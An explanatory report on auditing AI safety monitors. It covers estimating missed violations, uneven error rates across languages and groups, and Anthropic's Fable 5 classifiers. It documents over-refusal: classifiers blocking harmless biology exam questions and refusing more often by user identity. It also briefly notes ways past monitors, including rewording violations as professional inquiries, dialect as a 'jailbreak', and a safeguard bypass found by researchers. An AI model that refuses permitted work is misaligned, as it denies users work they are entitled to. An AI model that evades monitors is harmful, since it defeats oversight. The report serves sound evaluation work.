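A company that reviews only flagged sessions cannot tell how many violations its monitor misses. Statisticians call this partial verification. In the earlier Swahili example, reviewers of the flagged sessions would find 43 violations but miss the other 57.

Ordinary audits cover only people whom the existing method selected, so they are a poor basis for comparing selection methods. Random audits fill this gap. The IRS audits some taxpayers at random, and *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used such audits from 2010–14 to study methods of choosing whom to audit. It found that more flexible classification models shifted the audit burden from high-income to middle-income taxpayers.

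Comparing the monitor with user reports is a weaker check. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said the monitor of its own coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. But employees can report only what they notice, and they may miss the same violations that the monitor misses. On Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between users' reports and how often users saw violating content.

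To estimate misses from a random audit, the operator weights each violation found by one divided by the probability of selecting that case. If reviewers audit 1,000 of the 98,900 unflagged coding sessions, each audited session represents 98.9 sessions. If they find one violation, the estimate is about 99 misses, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 550.

The true number in the coding example is 20, but an audit of this size has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. Most such audits would give an estimate of zero, and the rest would give 99 or more. Each estimate would be badly wrong, even though the estimates are right on average.

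Larger audits can also leave many violations undetected. Finding no violations in 3,000 random cases shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, 98,900 sessions would contain about 99 missed violations. The monitor caught 80, so it could have missed more than half of all violations.

Sampling more heavily from higher-scoring sessions makes better use of reviewers' time. The table shows a typical result for the coding example, with 3,000 reviews of unflagged sessions.

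| Score band | Sessions | Reviewed | Weight | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,079 | 1,079 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Next highest scores | 9,000 | 2,000 | 4.5 | 4 | 18 |
| All lower scores | 89,921 | 1,000 | 89.9 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated miss rate is 18 out of 98, or about 18%, close to the true 20%. A simple random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions would typically have contained at most one missed violation. However, although the reviewers found no violations in the bottom band, it could still contain up to about 270. If they had found one, the estimated number of missed violations would have risen by 90.

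This method works best for a monitor that already works well. In the English example, 17 of the 20 missed violations are in the middle band. If the operator divides the Swahili sessions the same way, only 33 of the 57 missed violations are in the middle band. The other 24 have low scores, so the operator would need to review many more low-scoring sessions to find them.

Pinterest runs an audit of this kind every day. Dobi and colleagues describe how the system selects content with probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, then weights the sampled items to correct for the uneven selection. Using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. In their simulations, selecting by the risk score narrowed the interval around the estimate by about 46%, but selecting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide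 as selecting by the score itself. Too much emphasis on suspicious content makes the estimate depend on a few items that were unlikely to be selected and therefore have very large weights.

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of these policy areas. It can afford this because a language model does most of the labelling and people check a random subsample. The model is independent of the systems that enforce Pinterest's rules. An AI company would need the same independence, because a labelling model that is as poor at Swahili as the monitor would overlook the same violations, and the audit would show few misses.

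Mistaken labels are an even bigger problem among unflagged sessions than near the cut-off. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy and the labeller mislabels 0.1% of harmless content as violating, about half of the apparent violations are false. Only 0.02% of unflagged coding sessions are violations. With the same labelling error, an audit of 1,000 sessions would produce one false violation on average, compared with 0.2 real ones. The estimate of 99 misses would then usually come from a reviewer's mistake. A second expert should check every apparent violation in the audit, which takes little work because there are so few. This check would not catch violations that the first reviewer overlooked.

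### Step 6: Compare the categories

The operator can now compare each category's cut-off, marginal hit rate, miss rate and false-alarm rate. If the cut-offs are the same but the marginal hit rates differ, the scores are miscalibrated. If the cut-offs differ, the operator should ask why someone set them differently. If the marginal hit rates agree but one category has many more misses, as in the Swahili example, the problem is the monitor's accuracy in that category, not its cut-off.

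Small samples can make these comparisons almost meaningless. *When Safe Skills Collide* had a human check 20 cases for each pattern of suspected risk. Across all patterns, about 18% of the flagged cases were valid, with a confidence interval of 11% to 27%. If 4 of the 20 cases for a single pattern were valid, the interval would be about 6% to 44%. An operator who compares dozens of languages will also find some large gaps by chance.

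If the comparison reveals a gap, the operator can test whether a different rule could reduce it without making the algorithm less accurate for either group. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) describe such a test in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*. They divide the data at random into two parts, use one to find a promising rule, and measure its performance on the other, because a rule that suited the sample by luck would otherwise look better than it is. They repeat this several times and take the median p-value, which must be below half the usual significance level (2.5% instead of 5%) to count as significant.

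Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that selected hospital patients for extra care and found that a different rule could make it much fairer without reducing its accuracy. A monitor's operator could test new cut-offs or a recalibrated score in the same way, but would need enough violations in both parts of the data, and the 100,000 sessions in the biology example contain only ten violations.

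### Planted and translated cases

If real violations are too rare to count, the operator can plant some. Distinguishing a 10% miss rate from a 20% one takes about 200 planted violations per category, far fewer than the random sessions an audit would have to cover. Planted cases also avoid most labelling errors, because whoever wrote them knows they are violations.

The main weakness of testing with planted cases is that they may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors on two sets of harmful conversations. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful cases in one set, where the checker behind the monitor had trained on similar examples. The other set consisted of people's attempts to make a model misbehave, and monitors that used a general-purpose checker caught fewer than 80% of those. Planted violations that resemble a monitor's training data could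 therefore make it look much better than it is. Anthropic's coding monitor did better on synthetic violations than on real ones, although the two sets contained different kinds of violation.

Artificial harmless cases can mislead too. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a cut-off for a monitor of AI agents that gave no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from either of two models. On new harmless tasks with different wording and source formats, the monitor flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. The rates rose because the new tasks differed from those used to set the cut-off. Chance cannot explain the rise, since zero false alarms in 192 cases suggests a rate below about 1.6%.

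This matters for anyone who uses labelled cases to choose new cut-offs. Schirmer and colleagues choose the cut-off that flags as much as possible while satisfying this condition, where n is the number of labelled harmless cases, R is the share of them that the monitor flags, and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate:

nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

With n labelled harmless cases, the formula cannot guarantee a false-flag rate below 1/(n + 1), even if the monitor flags none of them. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 0.1% in each language would therefore require at least 999 harmless cases per language, drawn from real traffic. The method can also limit the miss rate, but that requires labelled violations, and planted ones would work only if they closely resembled real violations.

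An operator can compare languages more directly by taking real English sessions with scores near the cut-off, translating them into Swahili and scoring them again. The content stays roughly the same, so differences in what English and Swahili speakers ask about cannot explain a change in score. The test also doesn't require anyone to decide which sessions are violations. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) similarly compares how safely each chat model responds in other languages with how safely it responds in English, using a statistical method from exam scoring that accounts for differences between prompts.

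If scores fall after translation, the monitor is less sensitive to the same request in Swahili. This does not show that the effective threshold is higher for Swahili speakers, because that also depends on how common violations are in real Swahili sessions. Translated text may also sound unnatural, and people who write in Swahili may mix in English or use slang that a translator would avoid. To check whether translation affected the scores, the operator can translate the Swahili versions back into English and score them again. If the scores return to their original level, the language probably caused the drop, but if they stay low, translation may have removed whatever made the sessions look suspicious.

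## Do monitors treat languages and groups of users differently?

Some of the first evidence of uneven flagging involved dialects of English. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. That year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same bias in all five. The bias came partly from the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, which reviews this work, reports that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its probable dialect. An operator who checked such a classifier against the original labels would have found little wrong, because the labels contained the same bias.

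### Five monitors in eleven languages

Gabriel Sabadin, Nicola Harding and Sarah Kingston, who wrote that review, also ran their own test. They took sentences from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, two public test suites that native speakers wrote or checked. Some sentences are harmless but resemble hate speech because they mention a minority, quote hate speech to object to it, or swear without attacking anyone. Others express hatred of a group without using slurs, swear words or open insults. A monitor that reacts only to particular words will flag many of the harmless sentences and miss much of the implicit hate.

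Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available monitors. The simplest is a lexicon, which flags any sentence that contains a listed offensive word. Another is a toxicity classifier with a cut-off of 0.5. The other three, PolyGuard and a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard, are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe. The table gives results for five of the eleven languages. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmless look-alikes flagged and the second is the share of implicit hate missed.

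| Monitor | English | French | Portuguese | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | 53% / 61% | 21% / 74% | 29% / 75% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 42% / 54% | 58% / 25% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 42% / 25% | 44% / 28% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% / 9% | 30% / 12% | 26% / 12% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
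| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 63% / 5% | 64% / 4% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

No monitor had both error rates below 20% in any of the eleven languages. The look-alikes are deliberately hard, so a monitor would raise far fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic. The differences between languages are more informative than the error rates themselves.

Sabadin and colleagues compared the monitors without depending on a cut-off by calculating how often each one gives a randomly chosen hateful sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 50%. In English, the large Qwen3Guard reached 84% and PolyGuard 87%. Both reached only 59% in Arabic and 54% in romanised Hindi, the Latin spelling that many people use online. At its normal setting, the large Qwen3Guard flagged 37% of the hateful Arabic sentences and 29% of the harmless ones, so its flag is weak evidence that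 an Arabic sentence is hateful.

The sentences were clear enough for individual native speakers to classify them with 86% accuracy in Arabic and 92% in Hindi. These figures average their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones. Across all languages, the monitors were reliably less accurate than native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of monitor and language.

Switching from the small Qwen3Guard to the large one raised the average ranking score but widened the gap between languages. The score rose only from 55% to 59% in Arabic and did not change in romanised Hindi, while the average for the other nine languages rose from 65% to 81%. PolyGuard did no better, even though its training data included both Arabic and romanised Hindi.

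Developers built the three guard models to judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, so a hate speech test takes them outside their intended task. That could explain poor scores in general, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the drop from 84% in English to 59% in Arabic. The suites are also not translations of each other, so some of the differences may come from how people wrote the sentences in each language. All eleven languages are better resourced than Somali, for example, where performance might well be worse.

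The researchers also have a commercial interest. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises it. They argue that monitors should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, an approach Tuteliq works on. They did not test a Tuteliq product, and although their results show that the existing monitors do badly, they don't show that the alternative would do better.

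### What a fixed cut-off does to each language

The toxicity classifier shows how calibration can affect which errors are more common in each language. Its typical score for a harmless sentence that resembles hate speech is 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a cut-off of 0.5 for both languages, it flags the typical harmless sentence in Portuguese but not in French. Portuguese speakers therefore get more false alarms, and French speakers get less protection from hate speech.

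Separate cut-offs could give the two languages the same false-alarm rate, but they would not make the classifier much more useful. A monitor that could not tell hateful sentences from harmless ones at all would flag the same share of both, so its false-alarm rate and miss rate would add up to 100%. This classifier's rates add up to 94% in English, 96% in French and 82% in Portuguese. When the sum is that close to 100%, moving the cut-off mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

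How much the lexicon flags in each language depends on how many words it lists, much as the classifier's flagging depends on calibration. The lexicon covers English well and flags more than half of the English look-alikes. Its Arabic coverage is poor, so it flags almost nothing and misses all the implicit hate. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so it cannot match Hindi written in Latin letters. Across the eleven languages, those with more false alarms tended to have fewer misses, with a rank correlation of −0.91 for the lexicon and −0.73 for the classifier.

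The lexicon and all three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate there. The lexicon missed all of it, as it also did in Arabic. In an audit that counted only false alarms, Hindi speakers would wrongly appear to be the best-treated group.

The large Qwen3Guard, by contrast, flags about as many harmless look-alikes in Arabic as in English, but misses seven times as much hate in Arabic. It is worse at telling hate from harmless sentences in Arabic, so a new Arabic cut-off could reduce the misses only by flagging many more harmless sentences. As in the Swahili example, such a difference in ability can break the monotone-ratio condition and make the robust outcome test give a wrong result. HateCheck cannot show whether the effective thresholds differ, because its sentences are not a sample of real traffic.

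### Gaps that arise by chance

A monitor that is equally accurate in every language will usually appear to do better in some than in others, because measured error rates vary by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a monitor with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, tested on 100 cases per language. The gap between the best and worst languages averaged 9.2 percentage points. It fell to 4.6 points with 400 cases per language, and rose to 11.1 points with 20 languages of 100 cases each.

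The bootstrap interval, the usual way to express this uncertainty, doesn't work for the best-minus-worst gap. An analyst calculates the interval by drawing new samples from the data many times and recalculating the gap each time. Because the gap can never be negative, the interval never included zero in the simulations, even when the true gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

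Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. The analyst shuffles the results among the languages, keeping the number of cases in each language fixed, and records the new gap. The average gap over thousands of shuffles is the gap to expect if language made no difference. HateCheck generates many sentences from one template, and a monitor that fails on one of them will probably fail on the others, so the analyst has to shuffle whole templates. There are only about 20 templates of implicit hate per language, which makes the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent sentences.

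| Monitor | Error | Observed gap (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | Harmless flagged | 52.7 | 8.5 |
| Lexicon | Hate missed | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| Toxicity classifier | Harmless flagged | 22.6 | 10.1 |
| Toxicity classifier | Hate missed | 35.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | Harmless flagged | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | Hate missed | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | Harmless flagged | 12.3 | 12.6 |
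| PolyGuard | Hate missed | 39.3 | 12.7 |

For the two larger guard models, the rate of missed hate varies across languages far more than chance would explain, but the rate of false alarms does not. PolyGuard flags 69% of harmless sentences in Arabic, more than in any other language, and also misses an unusual amount of Arabic hate. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that both failures affect Arabic. The evidence for the missed hate is strong, but their conclusion is weakened because the extra false alarms could easily be due to chance.

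If a monitor's error rate is 20% in one language and 10% in the others, detecting the difference takes about 200 cases per language, roughly as many as comparing just two categories. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per language.

### Separate thresholds and their price

If a single cut-off works better for some languages than others, the operator can set a separate one for each language. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, tried this on systems that sort news articles by topic in 16 African languages and tweets by sentiment in 14. Neither task is safety monitoring, but each system labels the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person, and an operator might combine a monitor with human reviewers in the same way.

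The threshold comes from a set of n articles whose correct topics are known. For each article, the analyst computes s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct topic. A high s means that the model did badly. The analyst sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the acceptable error rate, 10% in this study. With 199 articles, k is 180. The 180th score is q, and a topic remains a candidate for a new article if the model gives it a probability of at least 1 − q. The system assigns a topic if exactly one candidate remains, and otherwise a person decides. As long as new articles resemble the old ones, the correct topic will be among the candidates at least 90% of the time, so at most 10% of all articles can get a wrong automatic label.

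That promise holds only on average if the analyst sets one threshold for all the languages together. The correct topic was among the candidates for 90.2% of articles overall, but for 77.5% in Somali, 83.7% in Tigrinya and 86.8% in Swahili. The figure for Nigerian Pidgin was 96.4%. Languages with many examples and confident predictions influenced the threshold most, which made it too lenient for the languages where the model was least reliable.

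Separate thresholds brought every language to between 89.1% and 91.0% without retraining. Accuracy on the Somali articles that the system labelled by itself rose from 79.5% to 94.4%, but the system sent 42.9% of Somali articles to people, up from 9.5%. It sent 16.5% of Swahili articles and fewer than 8% of Nigerian Pidgin articles to people.

The result was more extreme for tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya, which were not in the sentiment model's training data. With the pooled threshold, the system still labelled 9.3% of the Oromo tweets and 16.8% of the Tigrinya tweets itself. About a third of those labels were correct, no better than guessing among three options. With a separate threshold for each language, the system sent at least 95% of the tweets in both languages to people.

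Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough to set thresholds. A monitor would need many more because the violations it looks for are rare. The examples must also resemble live traffic. When Vangala and Navya set thresholds on one official part of the tweet data and tested them on another, coverage in Moroccan Arabic fell to 79.8%. The system also has to recognise the language of each message, which is harder for languages with little data.

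If a monitor's operator used this method, error rates would be more even, but Somali speakers would wait for a human decision, or have a person read their messages, far more often than speakers of Nigerian Pidgin. Whether the operator owes them equal error rates despite this difference is a moral question. Vangala and Navya recommend treating a high review rate as a reason to collect more training data, not to relax the standard.

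### False alarms in Hindi and Thai

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on two of its guard models, also gives error rates for a guard model on its intended task, sorting harmful from harmless requests to a chatbot. In the table, the first figure is the false-alarm rate and the second is the miss rate.

| Languages | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% / 0.3% | 16.1% / 0.3% |
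| European and Semitic | 16.2% / 1.0% | 12.7% / 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% / 1.4% | 17.6% / 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% / 2.0% | 17.8% / 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% / 5.8% | 60.7% / 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% / 8.7% | 52.6% / 12.0% |

The smaller model flags about two-thirds of harmless requests in the last two groups, about three times the comparable English rate of 22.1%. The company instead compares this with an English rate of 4.3%, which comes from other benchmarks and makes the false-alarm rate look sixteen times as high. The group names are also probably too broad. The company's averages match a calculation over the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark whose only Indic language is Hindi and whose only Southeast Asian language is Thai.

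Both error rates are higher in Hindi than in English, which suggests that the models are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Hindi. By a rough estimate using the bell-curve model from the coding and biology example, the smaller model's curves for harmless and harmful requests are about 3.5 standard deviations apart in English and only 1.1 in Hindi. If the company raised the Hindi cut-off until the false-alarm rate fell to the English level, the smaller model would miss about 37% of harmful Hindi requests instead of 6%.

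Training data caused a similar problem in an earlier version. The company had translated only harmful examples into other languages, so the model learned to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. Adding harmless translations reduced the problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the remaining false alarms partly to a low share of harmful examples in the two weak groups, 28.7% for Indic languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian ones. This can't be the main reason, because the reported shares are even lower for the European, East Asian and Arabic-script groups, where the model does much better.

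The training data cover 46 languages, including Swahili and Somali, but the published breakdown includes no African languages. The company also told the language models it used as translators to write Hindi only in Devanagari, which excludes the romanised Hindi on which Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard did badly.

Adding training data in the languages where monitors perform poorly may help more than changing the cut-offs. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assembled about 25,000 training examples in each of ten Indic languages. They report that their guard model beats an earlier multilingual one in every language they compared. They relied heavily on machine translation for both the training and test examples, so the improvement could be smaller on messages that people actually type.

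These comparisons assume that a violation is the same thing in every language, and sometimes it isn't. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 17 laws and policy documents on AI in 13 jurisdictions, with separate rules and test cases for each. It treats French and Canadian French as two settings. A monitor that misses more violations in one setting may be worse at the language, or the local rules may forbid things that its developers never meant it to catch. An operator who audits with one definition of a violation everywhere therefore has to check separately whether the monitor follows local rules. Wording also affected detection, as PolyGuard recognised 67% of the plainly worded violations and 21% of those reworded to sound like professional inquiries.

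### Who is speaking and who is mentioned

The findings about African American English concern who wrote a text, but a monitor may also flag texts differently depending on whom they are about. Members of a minority are harmed if a monitor flags their harmless messages too readily, but they benefit if it readily flags requests to demean them.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) studied the first kind of reaction by asking two chat models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, he didn't describe himself, and the instruction was in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. One model never refused. The other, Google's Gemma 3, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white.

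Refusals nearly disappeared when the instruction was in dialect, and the paper also concludes that dialect works as a "jailbreak", but most of the drop came from leaving out the description of the user. Out of about 2,200 responses to each version, Gemma gave 630 evasive answers to the self-described Black user, 116 to requests in African American English and 95 to requests in plain standard English. Singaporean English, with 16, was the only dialect that drew fewer evasive answers than the standard version.

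Very few of these refusals concerned safety. Of the 1,743, 38 were outright refusals and the rest were evasions, such as asking to see the full prompt. The self-described white user received the most outright refusals, 15. The study also measures a chat model's behaviour rather than a separate monitor's flags, and Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect instructions with a language model's help. It is good evidence that one sentence about the user can change how a model responds, but weak evidence about how monitors treat dialects.

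Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of reaction in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* by running three guard models on web sentences that mention people of different genders and origins.

| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Non-binary people | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
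| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |

All three monitors flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men, and sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people. But two of them flagged sentences about non-binary people no more often than sentences about men. The largest gap was in Llama Guard, which flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

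These flag rates have the same weakness as every benchmark test. The sample contains only sentences that at least one of four older filters had flagged, and the researchers did not establish how many in each group were harmful. One of those filters, a list of sexual words, matched 99.3% of the Central American sentences but 46.4% of the Western European ones. The guard models may therefore have reacted to sexual content that was more common in the Central American sentences.

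Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. This suggests many of the flags were false alarms, but it does not show that false alarms were more common for some groups. The sample also contained extra cases where the filters and guard models disagreed. The students weighed the harm of keeping each text against the harm of removing it, which is not how the guard models classify text.

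*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) offers a fairer comparison because it changes only the group named in each request. It uses 800 templates for requests to demean people, such as an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs, and fills in 41 groups. The requests are equally harmful whichever group they name, so a monitor or model that applied one standard would refuse them equally often. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 refused at different rates depending on the group. Among religious groups, they were most likely to refuse requests about Jews and Muslims, and they refused more often for Mexicans than for Americans, Canadians or French people. Gemini and Llama also refused more often for transgender people than for men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. These are 2024 models, and most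 of the refusals came from the chat models themselves.

Both studies' results could be explained by safety systems flagging text more readily when it names certain groups, as if the threshold were lower. Writers who mention transgender people would then face more false alarms, and transgender people would get more protection from abuse. But the guard models might instead be less accurate on such texts. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to compare the rates of false alarms and missed harms on harmless and harmful sentences that differ only in the group they name. Khorramrouz and Levy used only harmful requests, and Stranisci and colleagues did not match their sentences across groups.

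## Do monitors treat task domains differently?

The differences between languages and groups of users seem to be mostly unintended results of training data and calibration. But developers sometimes deliberately make a monitor stricter in one subject and announce it. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as the most capable model it had offered to the public.

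### Blocking biology on purpose

Fable 5 came with separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers). A request that triggered a classifier went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also told users that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back.

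Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic no longer thought this was enough, because well-funded groups might seek help with dangerous research and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the model behind Fable 5 was better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Researchers use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the ability to make these predictions could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

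According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. It wanted the classifier to flag harmful requests, dual-use requests that could serve good or bad ends, and a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. At launch, this margin also included requests that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic therefore chose a very low effective threshold for biology, which the danger of a biological weapon may or may not justify.

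A small pseudonymous test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how low the classifier's threshold was. The tester gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
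| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions through the same software, so the blocks came from Fable 5's classifiers. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Such a question is about as unlikely to be part of an attack as a textbook question about computer security, and the chance is close to zero for both. Yet the classifiers blocked the giraffe question and passed the security question, so they treated the two subjects unequally. With only 15 questions per subject, the block rates are uncertain. The true rate for computer security could be as high as about 20%, and the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance.

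In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules for which content to block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expects everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework to improve most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

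### A wider margin for cybersecurity

The cybersecurity classifiers also have a safety margin, but Anthropic drew finer distinctions within the subject. After the launch, it published a list of what it wants the classifiers to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
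| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, education | Allow |

This list helps explain why the exam questions on computer security passed. Education counts as benign use in cybersecurity, whereas the biology classifier made no exception for education at launch. The cybersecurity classifiers were still strict about other requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, an organisation that tests models.

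According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the cybersecurity margin much larger than in any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls on the model on June 12, Anthropic suspended access for all users and trained a stricter classifier. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

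Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so these extra flags are mistakes by its own standard. It expected them and accepted them in order to block the technique. It chose how strict to be overall, but nobody decided to set a lower threshold for programmers fixing ordinary bugs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, reports that Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the new model than for the less capable Opus 5 because the new model is better at hacking. In tests on real cybersecurity traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly less than Fable 5's had, but more than Opus 5's. The same harmless request can therefore pass on one Claude model and trigger a fallback on another. The biology safeguards stayed the same as for Fable 5.

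On the software vendor Waxell's blog, Logan Kelly quotes Anthropic as telling Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the new cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this large improvement for programmers comes from a change in what Anthropic allows. Fable 5.1 may now look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic still blocks it from looking for them in compiled programs because such requests are more likely to come from attackers, who often lack the source code.

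This last distinction may not be a double standard, since a monitor that applied the same effective threshold to both kinds of request would still flag the riskier kind more often. Anthropic has not published what share of either kind comes from attackers, so outsiders cannot check whether the difference in treatment matches the difference in risk.

### What an average over sessions hides

An overall flag rate below 5% depends heavily on what people use the model for. The Batch reports that Fable 5 fell back to another model on about 8% of the tasks in a general set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, and most of those were science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, it did so on about 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures,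 so the classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the questions.

Suppose 2% of sessions are about biology, and a tenth of those are professional research that the classifier still blocks after the August revision. These numbers are invented but consistent with Anthropic's figures.

| Sessions | Number | Flagged at launch | Flagged after an 85% cut in biology flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional biology research | 200 | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) |
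| Other biology | 1,800 | 1,600 (89%) | 70 (4%) |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 2,940 (3%) | 2,940 (3%) |
| All | 100,000 | 4,740 (4.7%) | 3,210 (3.2%) |

At launch, the classifiers flag nine out of ten biology sessions, but the overall rate is below 5% because few sessions are about biology. After the revision, the classifiers rarely affect students and patients, but professional researchers are no better off, and their share of biology flags rises from 11% to 74%. An operator who reported only the overall rate, or even the rate for all biology sessions, would miss this difference.

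Averages also don't show how often the same person is affected. At the average rate in the example, someone who uses the model for 20 sessions a week would expect about one to be flagged, while a virologist with the same habits would expect all 20 to be flagged. Counting sessions can also understate the disruption within them, since a session with one diverted request counts the same as one in which every request is diverted.

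A flag rate for each profession would be more informative, but Anthropic may not know its users' professions. It could instead publish rates by subject, with virology separate from school biology. People who repeatedly hit fallbacks may give up on the model or stop asking about biology, which would lower the flag rate even if the classifier had not improved.

### Flags without outcomes

None of the published figures for Fable 5 is a hit rate, meaning the share of people stopped who were planning harm. The 5%, 85% and 60% figures measure only how often the safeguards intervened, or how much less often they did so after a revision, so neither the outcome test nor the robust outcome test can be applied to them. The MMLU exam questions are more informative. They are all known to be harmless, so the share blocked is a false-alarm rate, but for the same reason they cannot provide a hit rate.

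Before calculating a hit rate, Anthropic would have to decide what counts as a violation. The classifier is supposed to flag dual-use research whoever asks for it, so flagging a vaccine researcher's question about a virus is correct under the company's rules, but it is a false alarm if only people with harmful aims count as violators. Suppose two of the professional research sessions in the example come from people planning harm, and no other biology sessions do.

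| Definition of a violation | Hit rate in biology at launch | Hit rate after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Any request for dual-use research | 11% | 74% |
| A request from someone planning harm | 0.1% | 0.7% |

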